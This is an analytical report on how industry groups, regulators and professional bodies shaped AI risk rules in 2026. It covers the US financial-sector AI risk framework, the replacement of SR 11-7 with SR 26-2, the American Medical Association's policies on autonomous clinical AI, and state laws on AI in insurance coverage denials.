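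More than 100 financial entities took part, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). They ranged from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, insurers and investment firms. That breadth makes it unlikely that one bank dictated the result, but a few organisations were involved at every stage. The Bank Policy Institute led the creation of the Cyber Risk Institute, lends it staff and holds the council's vice chair position. PNC's security chief sits on the institute's board, another PNC executive chairs the council, and PNC's chief executive, William Demchak, belonged to the oversight group.

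Treasury officials brought the two sides together, then published and promoted the result. A framework that helped banks adopt AI with fewer mishaps suited the administration as well as the banks. In *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, the department places the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan and promises "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it adds that it expects finance to adopt AI faster and more widely.

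Consumer groups had no seat on the council. *Financial Services Sector*, published by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists financial companies, market operators and industry bodies as members, but no organisation of consumers or borrowers and no frontier developer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau appears on the government side, so a public agency with a duty to consumers could have represented them. The Treasury also mentions unnamed "other key stakeholders" in the oversight group, so a consumer organisation may have contributed, but KPMG and American Banker do not mention one among the participants they describe.

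In insurance, consumer advocates took part in public hearings and left a record of what they asked for. The Treasury released the banking framework in finished form, so it is much harder to tell who asked for any particular control or what the group rejected.

The Treasury's publication of the framework changed how people described it. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026), an article in a magazine for community bankers, introduced it with the words "Regulators are now giving banks a leg up". The Cyber Risk Institute also uses the connection. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had asked for comments on sound practices for AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the institute described the framework as developed under the Treasury's "auspices" and recommended that the board refer to it in its final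 report. If the board agrees, guidance for regulators around the world will refer to a document that American firms helped to write.

### Questionnaire, stages and controls

The framework builds on one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published for all industries in January 2023. NIST sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and responsibilities, *maps* the uses of a system and what could go wrong, *measures* those risks, and *manages* them by deciding what to do. Each function has categories and subcategories, but these are general. The financial framework adds a level below the subcategories, the control objective, which describes a policy, process or operational step that reduces a risk.

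The framework has 230 control objectives. KPMG counts 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. For example, control GV-1.1.1, "AI Legal, Regulatory, & Policy Integration", falls under NIST's subcategory Govern 1.1, which says that organisations should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to AI. Under the control, a firm should identify the laws, contracts and industry requirements that apply, write them into its policies and procedures, and check that it still complies when they change.

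A firm does not begin with all 230. It first completes a questionnaire on six subjects: the business impact of its AI, governance, how it deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages:

- **Initial:** AI has no role in critical functions or business decisions. Only 21 control objectives apply.
- **Minimal:** The firm uses AI for non-critical tasks that involve neither customers nor sensitive data.
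- **Evolving:** AI influences some outcomes, but the firm does not use it for critical business decisions or build its own models.
- **Embedded:** AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, using sensitive data or the firm's own models. All 230 control objectives apply.

The firm then uses a spreadsheet, the risk and control matrix, to find the objectives for its stage. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls for each objective and four examples of evidence that they work.

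The framework is voluntary, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) points out, and is presented as a complement to existing frameworks. American Banker's description of it as "mandating" vendor checks and shutdown mechanisms is therefore misleading. A firm that ignores those controls breaks no rule unless another law already requires them.

### A loan-screening tool at a mid-sized bank

A hypothetical bank with $12 billion in assets buys a tool to screen applications for personal loans. The tool scores each applicant. Applicants with high scores go straight to approval, and a loan officer reviews the rest. The bank's only other use of AI is a program that helps staff draft emails.

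The bank is hard to place in a single stage because the questionnaire rates it as a whole, while most of the danger comes from one tool. That tool uses income and credit records to approve some applicants without a person's involvement, and lending is a critical function, which suggests the Embedded stage. But the bank has built no models of its own and has barely used AI elsewhere, which looks more like Evolving.

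The bank also grades itself. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* calls the questionnaire subjective and says people in the same bank may disagree about the answers. FTI recommends choosing the more advanced stage when in doubt, because a bank that underestimates its use of AI will miss controls it needs. Banks have a financial reason to underestimate, since every additional control takes staff time.

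Suppose the bank follows FTI's advice and chooses Embedded. Under GV-1.1.1, its lawyers list the laws that apply to the tool, starting with those against discrimination in lending. The bank adds the tool to a central inventory of its AI systems, another control American Banker describes. The purchasing department asks the vendor where its training data came from and how it handles applicants' information. If the vendor refuses to answer, the bank has to decide whether to buy the tool anyway, as insurers do under the NAIC's bulletin.

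The bank then tests the tool, working through the financial controls under NIST's Measure subcategories for privacy (2.10) and for fairness and bias (2.11). It might compare approval rates for different groups of applicants, then check whether differences in ability to repay explain any gap. It also names the loan officers who can override the tool and prepares a way to switch it off and return to manual review if its scores become unreliable.

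At the end, the bank has a file showing who is responsible for each control and what evidence supports it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that examiners will ask for this file, because frameworks become "examination scaffolding". Lawyers who sell compliance advice have an interest in that prediction. KPMG, which contributed to the framework, also sells services to firms that adopt it, and received about $411,000 in consulting fees from the institute in 2024. But regulators have already accepted one of the institute's documents, the Cyber Profile, as a substitute for their own, which gives the prediction some support.

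### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

Before the framework existed, examiners already had guidance that covered much of the same ground. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. It deals with "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

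SR 11-7 asked banks to validate their models by checking that each model's design made sense, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. People who had not built the model were supposed to challenge it, and they needed enough skill, standing and incentive to do so properly. SR 11-7 also set out duties for boards and senior managers and asked banks to review their policies every year. It was guidance and did not have the force of law, but banks spent heavily on following it because examiners used it.

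On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with much shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The main differences below come from the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks most affected | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
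| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those that apply mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories; simple calculations and fixed rules are out |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Who validates | Detailed expectations on independence, including reporting lines and pay | The rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
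| Falling short of the guidance | No promise of leniency | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

A footnote qualifies the last row. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. An examiner can therefore object to a dangerous model, but has to show more than a departure from the guidance.

At $12 billion, the imaginary bank falls below the new threshold, although the guidance may still be relevant if the bank relies heavily on complex models. A conventional statistical scoring tool would still count as a model. If the vendor replaced it with a language model that read applications and recommended decisions, the guidance would not cover the new tool, even though it would be harder to test. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models in the same bulletin.

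### What the bank associations wanted

The American Bankers Association welcomed the replacement guidance on the day it appeared. Its president, Rob Nichols, told the association's *Banking Journal* that the old guidance predated generative AI, had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and had made it harder for banks to innovate (*Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance*, 2026). He added that the association had consistently urged regulators to update it and clarify what they expected.

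The updated guidance sets lighter expectations for banks but gives them limited clarity. A bank now knows that the guidance does not apply to its chatbot, but not which controls would satisfy an examiner who asks about one. Nichols nevertheless praised the exclusion, saying it would help banks of all sizes pursue responsible innovation. He also welcomed the agencies' plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, which gives associations another chance to influence the eventual text.

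Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still address the risks of systems excluded from the guidance, even if regulators find the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance. Orrick likewise advised banks to rely on their general risk management for such systems. That advice favours banks with experienced compliance departments, which can design suitable controls themselves or adapt the 230 in the industry framework.

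It is unclear how much the associations influenced SR 26-2. The agencies cite "industry feedback" among their reasons, alongside supervisory experience and changes in technology. But there is no banking equivalent of the insurers' letter on vendors, which can be compared directly with the edited clause. Nichols's stated request was general, and an agency could have met it with stricter guidance on generative AI as easily as with an exclusion.

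The regulators also had their own reasons for moving in this direction. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the existing guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Orrick describes the April changes as part of a broader effort by the agencies to make supervision less prescriptive and focus it on material financial risk. In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking and wanted a lighter approach to low-risk AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*).

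Banks were also pressing the Federal Reserve on capital. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association had sued over its stress tests of large banks, and in December 2026 they asked the court to dismiss their case, citing recent Federal Reserve decisions. The case shows that the two associations had the means to challenge a regulator, and that the regulator's policy was changing in ways they could accept. SR 26-2 most likely came about because officials already favoured lighter supervision and the associations gave them further reasons for it. The evidence is too limited to show that the associations were decisive.

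### Frameworks for examiners in autumn 2026

State supervisors acted first to fill the gap. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, a regulators' association, published an AI guide for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and the guide gives their examiners questions, documents to request and tiers of risk (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It covers generative AI and extends to financial technology companies (PYMNTS, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). By mid-November, state regulators were bringing AI into their routine examinations.

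The state supervisors had a wider range of advisers than the banks' sector council. In 2024, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) set up an AI advisory group with members from universities, the financial industry and non-profit organisations. The group gave non-profits an official channel to the supervisors, though they may not have influenced the guide.

The OCC followed in November with its own framework for examiners, as Jaeger (2026) reported in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial intelligence", following an executive order published in October 2026. The OCC defines the term to cover existing AI as well as its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it does not imply that banks have machines more intelligent than people. The OCC discloses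 that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed and approved it.

The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Examiners are to consider what happens if a system fails, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

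The OCC appears to have developed its framework separately from the industry's. Its executive summary and its account of the six pillars mention neither the Cyber Risk Institute's framework nor NIST's, and rely instead on SR 26-2, a federal definition of AI and the executive order. Both the OCC and industry frameworks cover human oversight, vendor risk, testing and recovery from failure, but so would almost any document on AI risk. Their different methods for deciding what a bank needs are a clearer sign of separate work. The industry's questionnaire assigns a stage to the whole institution, while the OCC looks at the consequences of each use. The OCC would therefore treat the imaginary bank's loan-screening tool as more serious than its email program without first classifying the bank.

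The industry's framework could still influence an examination. The OCC and the state supervisors both belong to the public committee that worked with the sector council, so they knew about its project. The state guide's questions and document requests are similar in form to the framework's controls and evidence, but so is the NAIC's evaluation tool, and examiners have long worked this way. Even if no regulator copied from the framework, a bank that has completed its control matrix can hand over much of what an OCC or state examiner is likely to request.

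Some observers thought examiners did not need a new framework. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued in September that examiners already had tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC partly agrees. It tells examiners to include AI in their existing work on credit, operations and compliance rather than treat it as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to decide how much AI risk they will accept.

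### Singapore's division of the work

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both the central bank and the financial regulator, drafted guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions. A consortium of financial firms wrote a companion handbook on how to put such expectations into practice. The firms contributed the practical knowledge that Streeck and Schmitter credit to associations, but the regulator still set the expectations.

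American banks received practical detail from the industry framework in February 2026, before their federal supervisors told examiners in November how to look at generative AI. Singapore's guidelines also reached the United States through the industry. KPMG lists them among the American framework's references, along with the EU AI Act and SR 11-7. The American agencies withdrew SR 11-7 two months after the framework appeared, but the framework still links to the expectations it set.

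The Singaporean arrangement is attractive for the public because it makes it harder for firms to define success in terms they can easily meet. But it does not automatically give consumers a say. A consortium of financial firms has the same reasons as an American sector council to overlook the interests of people whose applications its members reject.

### Who does the work and who bears the loss

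Deployers do most of the work under the framework. They complete the questionnaire, keep the inventory, test the systems and collect evidence. They can pass some of this work on by questioning their vendors, and the framework is also meant for those vendors. But a small bank, like a small insurer, may be unable to make a large vendor cooperate. In SR 26-2, the agencies recognise that a bank may be unable to validate a vendor's model or get the information it requested, and say only that the principles of model risk management still apply.

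The most valuable exemptions are in the federal guidance, which mostly doesn't apply to banks with $30 billion or less in assets and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI at any bank. In the voluntary framework, exemptions depend on a bank's stage. A bank at the Initial stage can set aside 209 of the 230 controls, which is sensible if it barely uses AI, but a bank that has misjudged its stage could skip controls it needs.

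Neither document specifies who bears the loss when a loan-screening tool makes a mistake. A bank will soon notice if the tool approves people who cannot repay, because it loses money. If the tool rejects people who would have repaid, they lose the loan and the bank forgoes a profit that nobody records, so it has less incentive to find these errors. The fairness controls address this imbalance, but applicants cannot enforce them and have to rely on lending law, which entitles them to the reasons for a refusal and prohibits discrimination.

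Those reasons depend on someone being able to explain the decision. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, the Cyber Risk Institute asked for less emphasis on full technical transparency because banks may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a result. It proposed that supervisors rely more on testing, monitoring, documentation and limits on what the model may do. The Institute describes the technology fairly, and its proposal is reasonable for internal tasks, where good testing may reveal more than a plausible explanation would. In lending, the proposal would suit banks that want to use opaque models better than it would suit rejected applicants, who need to know what to correct or challenge.

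The framework sets no formal barrier to newcomers. Anyone can download it free, and its stages spare small institutions from starting with hundreds of controls. The burden grows later, when an expanding bank or a start-up vendor has to produce evidence on the scale of a 400-page guide. Large banks already employ people for this, and many helped to write the controls. If examiners or customers come to expect the full set, established firms will find it easier to supply. The $30 billion threshold has the opposite effect because it reduces what supervisors expect from smaller banks, so the two texts together do not clearly entrench the largest ones.

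### Pressure for stricter supervision

In September 2026, state attorneys general objected to the federal approach and warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Federal agencies had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The OCC's framework, which appeared after their complaint, is guidance that examiners can use when supervising banks, but it creates no new duties for the banks themselves.

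Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and to escalate their criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI makes worse. Her objection applies even to a well-written framework, because an examiner who finds a weakness also needs the authority to make the bank fix it.

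Streeck and Schmitter's bargain depends on a credible threat of stricter regulation from the state, but for most of 2026 the federal bank regulators were offering lighter regulation instead. That may change in the next Congress, when Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to a 3 December report in the American Bankers Association's journal. As chair, she could call regulators and bankers to hearings on the guidance, though she could not rewrite it without the agencies or a new law.

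## Medicine: from physicians' resolutions to state laws

Physicians have left a fuller record of who asked for what than the banks and the Treasury did. The American Medical Association (AMA), which brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, publishes its members' proposals, its committees' advice and the text its delegates adopt. In June 2026 the delegates rejected their own committee's recommendation to ban AI from practicing medicine independently.

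The physicians' demands are harder to trace into law. State medical societies do much of the lobbying in legislatures, and those in California and Texas had helped pass AI laws before the national association took that vote.

### How the AMA makes policy

A policy usually starts as a resolution, which can be filed by a state society's delegation or by one of the AMA's sections, which represent groups such as physicians in private practice. The "whereas" clauses give the reasons for the resolution, and delegates vote on the "resolved" clauses. Some resolved clauses state a position, while others, labeled "Directive to Take Action," assign the association's staff a task, such as lobbying for a law or drafting one.

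A reference committee hears testimony and advises the House of Delegates, the AMA's policy-making body, to adopt the resolution, change it, reject it or refer it for study. Delegates need not follow the advice. Referral can take a year. In 2025 the House referred a report on a model act about advance directives, and a tracking table from the AMA (2026) shows that the board submitted a new report in June 2026.

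After a vote, staff write to agencies, brief legislators and prepare model bills. The AMA's policy on corporate ownership of medical practices, for example, is to offer model legislation to state medical associations that request it.

One of the 2026 proposals on AI began in the private practice section. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) asked the AMA to write two model bills. The first would declare that AI must not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The second would forbid the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to hold independent licences. The same clauses went to the full House as Resolution 246. The federation was an odd target for the second bill because it is an association of regulators, and state boards issue the licences.

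Tyroch was responding to Utah's decision to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, and to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that raised the possibility of AI prescribing drugs. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, had also published a model bill for an autonomous AI provider. This gave state legislators who wanted to license such a system a draft to work from, while the AMA had not yet provided one for legislators who opposed it.

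### From "augmented intelligence" to conditions on its use

The AMA adopted its first AI policy in June 2018 and called the technology "augmented intelligence". Its board had explained this preference in a report that May, according to *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* (Becker's Hospital Review). In a later brief for state legislators, the AMA (2024) says the term reflects its view that these tools support human decisions and do not replace them. By choosing this name, the AMA took a position on the role of machines in medicine before proposing any rule to enforce it.

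The 2018 policy was a mild request for AI that was transparent, clinically validated and checked for bias, and for practising physicians to have a say in its design. A year later, delegates added demands that concerned doctors' working conditions and income as well as patients. They said insurers and hospitals should not force physicians to use AI, or make them pay for it without adequate compensation. They also said payment for clinical AI should depend on good evidence that it works.

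The terminology was not settled, however. The Hospitalist reported that delegates at a June meeting debated one resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term and another on insurers' use of AI, but postponed both decisions until November.

A later governance policy, which Tyroch reprints, is more demanding. It calls for a "qualified human" to intervene at set points in clinical decisions, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. It says the physician should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater. Nurse practitioners do not qualify, even in states that let them treat patients independently.

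### What Texas asked for and what the House adopted

The resolution that led to the June 2026 vote came from Texas. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the Texas Medical Association, at its own annual meeting, adopted a policy against using AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. The association then asked the Texas delegation to take a similar resolution to the AMA. Pierce does not give that resolution's number, but the Texas wording matches Resolution 238, which asked the AMA to lobby for a legal ban.

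According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the votes, the committee considered Resolution 238 together with Tyroch's proposal and Resolution 249. Resolution 249 called for autonomous clinical AI to be licensed by "an appropriate body" and directly supervised by physicians. Some speakers wanted to refer the whole subject for study, while others said delay would be harmful. The committee recommended keeping the ban from Resolution 238 and adding a study of how states might regulate and license autonomous AI.

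The House kept the study and replaced the ban with conditions. The AMA will now lobby for laws under which autonomous or semiautonomous AI in healthcare must:

- work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician"
- respect continuity of care
- have transparent, auditable data showing that it is safe and effective
- meet relevant regulations, including those on liability and documentation
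- follow the AMA's existing AI policy.

The title is still "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", although the text no longer prohibits it in those words. The House did not adopt either of Tyroch's model bills or Resolution 249's request for a licensing body. Pierce credits the Texas policy with leading to the AMA's. That is a fair account of how the subject reached the floor, but Texas did not get the prohibition it asked for.

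By changing the wording, the House made room for autonomous AI that physicians control but kept the restriction on AI that competes with them. Software that adjusts a patient's insulin dose between appointments might count as an independent prescriptive tool under the Texas wording, but the adopted wording lets a physician direct its use if the other conditions are met. A company that offers the same service directly to patients, without a physician, fails the first condition however good its evidence is.

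The resolution's conditions also do not specify who should judge the safety data. The Coalition for Health AI has sought part of that role.

### From the June votes to the November meeting

The AMA lobbied on medical licences for AI before its study was due. In August 2026 it wrote to the Washington Medical Commission, which licenses physicians in Washington state, about two draft documents. It supported the first, a statement that AI cannot hold a medical licence under existing law, as a "straightforward and natural reading". The second was a policy on physicians' use of AI. The AMA praised the policy's rule that AI may inform but not independently diagnose, treat or prescribe, but objected to the passage on who is responsible for mistakes.

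That month the association also published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). A second framework, on the governance of AI agents (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*), followed in October. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summarises its main principle as requiring AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, and says it includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. The framework is soft law, but the AMA's staff can use it in lobbying.

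The House met again in Orlando from 6 to 10 November. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI" in its headline and announces a new policy that clarifies the technology's boundaries. In a press release, the AMA said that AI can augment physicians, "but don't call it doctor". In five months the association had moved from ordering a study of licences for AI to publicly opposing them.

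The October principle and the November position are compatible, but they could lead to different outcomes. If a system can gain authority through evidence, a good enough one might eventually work with very little supervision. It would still need a physician to work under if only people could hold licences, even after the evidence showed that the physician added nothing. State legislatures and medical boards will decide which principle prevails, since the AMA's vote does not bind them.

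### The dispute over refusals of coverage

Physicians made a narrower demand of health insurers, and on this one they have won state laws. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before they will pay for a scan, an operation or an expensive drug, a process called prior authorization. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. In insurance law, a refusal on that ground is an "adverse determination". AI can compare the request with clinical guidelines and recommend an answer within seconds.

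Many doctors suspect that this produces more refusals. In an AMA survey reported by Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61 percent of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing denials, and 75 percent said that denials had risen over the past five years. These figures reflect doctors' concerns and impressions and do not establish that AI caused the increase. Physicians also have a financial interest in the issue, because they lose income when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

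The AMA's fullest proposal is in its 2024 brief. Insurers may use automated systems to speed up approvals and payments, but a recommendation to deny or limit care must go automatically to a physician who is licensed in the patient's state and belongs to the specialty that usually treats the condition. The treating doctor must be able to discuss the case with that physician before a refusal. Insurers should also publish their systems' approval, denial and appeal rates, disclose information about training data, and undergo regular audits for bias and wrongful denials.

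Delegates extended this in June 2026. The AMA now wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind an adverse determination. It also wants audits every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or the guidelines. With annual audits alone, an insurer could replace a model the week after passing one and use the new model unaudited for most of a year.

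AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, does not defend using AI to deny care without human review. In June 2025, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced commitments by dozens of insurers to reform prior authorization. The insurers said medical professionals would continue to review requests that were not approved for clinical reasons. They also committed to issuing at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time from 2027 when doctors had supplied the necessary records, a target that would be difficult to meet without automation. AHIP also argued against the NAIC's possible model law on AI.

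Both associations accept that approvals can be automated and that a human should make refusals. They disagree over who that human must be, how much insurers must disclose and whether a statute should require any of it. AHIP's "medical professional" can be a less specialised and cheaper reviewer than the physician the AMA demands. Regulators can enforce a statute, whereas an insurer that breaks a voluntary commitment faces bad publicity.

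State regulators partly agree with the insurers. In March 2026 the NAIC wrote in a brief that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision (Crowell & Moring, *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, 2026). Federal officials had similarly told insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public health insurance programme for older people, in February 2024 that AI may assist with coverage decisions but may not override the rules on medical necessity.

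### California's SB 1120 and Texas's SB 815

Several states considered bills on insurers' AI in 2024. Proposals in Oklahoma and New York would have let AI approve coverage but required a physician to review any decision unfavourable to the patient. Of the bills that dealt with medical necessity, only California's SB 1120 passed that year, according to the AMA. Texas followed with SB 815 in 2025.

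In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 1120, and the California Medical Association was its "sponsor", the state's term for the organisation that asks for a bill. In Texas, Senator Charles Schwertner, a physician, wrote SB 815. Pierce says that the Texas Medical Association successfully backed the bill, which does not mean that the association drafted it.

| | AMA proposal (2024) | California SB 1120 | Texas SB 815 |
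|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse care | A physician licensed in the state and in the relevant specialty | A physician or other health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues | An appropriately trained and qualified human reviewer |
| What AI may do | Recommend a refusal, which goes to a physician | Assist the review, but not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | Not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
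| Outside checks | Regular audits and published denial rates | The tool must be open to audit | The Texas Department of Insurance may audit its use |

Both states kept the central rule of the physicians' national proposal, that a person must make the decision to refuse coverage, but omitted the requirement that this person be a physician in the same specialty. That requirement was the proposal's most expensive demand for insurers and the one most likely to create paid work for doctors.

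The wording has several origins. California already required a "competent" physician or other health professional to make decisions to deny care, so SB 1120 extended an old rule to new software. "Adverse determination" was an established term in Texas insurance law. The AMA's 2024 brief cannot have been the source of California's text, because it came out after the law had passed. At their June 2024 meeting, the AMA's delegates did oppose insurers' relying exclusively on software to deny or reduce certain claims, and resolved to seek a ban on automated denials, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Texas Influences a Dozen AMA Policies*. But California's bill had been before the legislature since February. The state medical society and existing state law explain SB 1120 better than the AMA does.

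The most consequential word in the Texas law is "partly". Read literally, it means that a reviewer who relies on an AI system's recommendation to refuse care has let the system make part of the decision. The life insurers tried to remove "augment" from the NAIC's evaluation tool because the word would have brought such systems within its scope. Texas does allow insurers to use AI for administrative support and fraud detection, so software may still collect and organise records. The difficult cases will be summaries that are presented as administrative help but leave out the facts that favour treatment.

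A reviewer could also comply with a rule requiring a physician to decide, yet exercise no medical judgment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster. Because reviews can be that quick, the provisions on audits and denial rates may protect patients more than those on the reviewer's qualifications.

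Insurers do most of the work of complying with these laws, and they can pass the cost on through higher premiums. If closer review prevents wrongful refusals, patients benefit, and so do the physicians who would have treated them. But state insurance law does not govern health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Many patients in California and Texas therefore have no protection under either statute.

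### Does a physician in charge make patients safer?

The AMA prefers that AI assist and clinicians decide, and a study of clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi supports that arrangement over medicine without AI. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 patient visits. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, which they could correct or ignore. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, which did not compare this arrangement with AI alone.

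In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians written cases that called for treatment decisions and let half of them use GPT-4. The physicians who used it scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than the others. They did not score measurably better than GPT-4 alone, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference either way.

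The gap can be much larger on difficult diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 published cases into exercises in which the participant had to ask questions and order tests. Their system diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly, while practising generalists averaged 20 percent. The doctors could not consult reference books or colleagues, which lowered their scores but is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

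Physicians who supervise AI may also become less skilled at the work themselves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined Polish endoscopists who had begun to use AI to find precancerous growths. When these doctors later worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before they began using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the decline. If the effect is real, a rule that depends on physicians to catch AI errors becomes less reliable as they get used to AI.

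None of these studies settles the matter, because written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients, noticing what they haven't mentioned and persuading reluctant ones to take a drug. The AMA says that AI's long-term effect on patients' outcomes remains an important concern. But requiring a physician to direct every use of AI is based on the assumption that the physician improves the result, and for some well-defined tasks, evidence from 2025 already suggested otherwise.

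### Protection of a profession's market

The AMA was defending the boundaries of medical work long before AI. At the same June 2026 meeting, delegates renewed a policy against letting advanced practice nurses work without physicians in the veterans' health system, and voted to oppose calling physicians "providers". Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* connects this with the association's campaign against "scope creep", its name for laws that let other professions do more of what physicians do. Two years earlier, a Texas delegate testified that only physicians should lead emergency departments.

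The demands on AI follow the same pattern, including a definition of "qualified human" that covers only physicians. In a report on prescribing, unrelated to AI, the AMA's reference committee said it supported state licensing partly because medical boards are "comprised almost entirely of physicians". Keeping decisions about AI with those boards therefore keeps them largely within the profession. This fits Stigler's prediction about occupations and control of entry.

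Market protection explains only part of the programme. Physicians gain little income from publishing insurers' denial rates or testing models for bias. The profession does not simply fear AI, either. It did not vote for the Texas ban, and JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2026 AMA survey in which 81 percent of physicians reported using AI at work, about twice the share in 2023.

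The two motives are easier to separate by asking which substitutes for a physician the AMA would accept. If patient safety were its only aim, it might accept another competent professional, later checks on a sample of decisions, or strong trial results, at least for low-risk tasks. The AMA's October principle leaves room for this in theory, but its lobbying position requires both good evidence and a physician's direction. The requirement for a physician's direction is hard to justify on safety alone, though the one for auditable safety data is easy to justify.

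A draft from Washington's commission gave physicians final authority over AI and full responsibility for any harm it caused, even if an employer had imposed the tool or the tool had failed. In its letter to the commission, the AMA supported the authority but opposed the full responsibility. It argued that more of the liability should go to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, often the developer, and warned that physicians would otherwise avoid AI. The objection is reasonable where a hospital requires doctors to use a tool with a hidden fault, but weaker where doctors were free to reject the output, because that freedom is the association's main argument for putting them in charge.

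### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different division of labour through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets Doctronic's AI independently renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Renewals are routine, paid work for doctors, and they are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and beyond that they check only a weekly sample.

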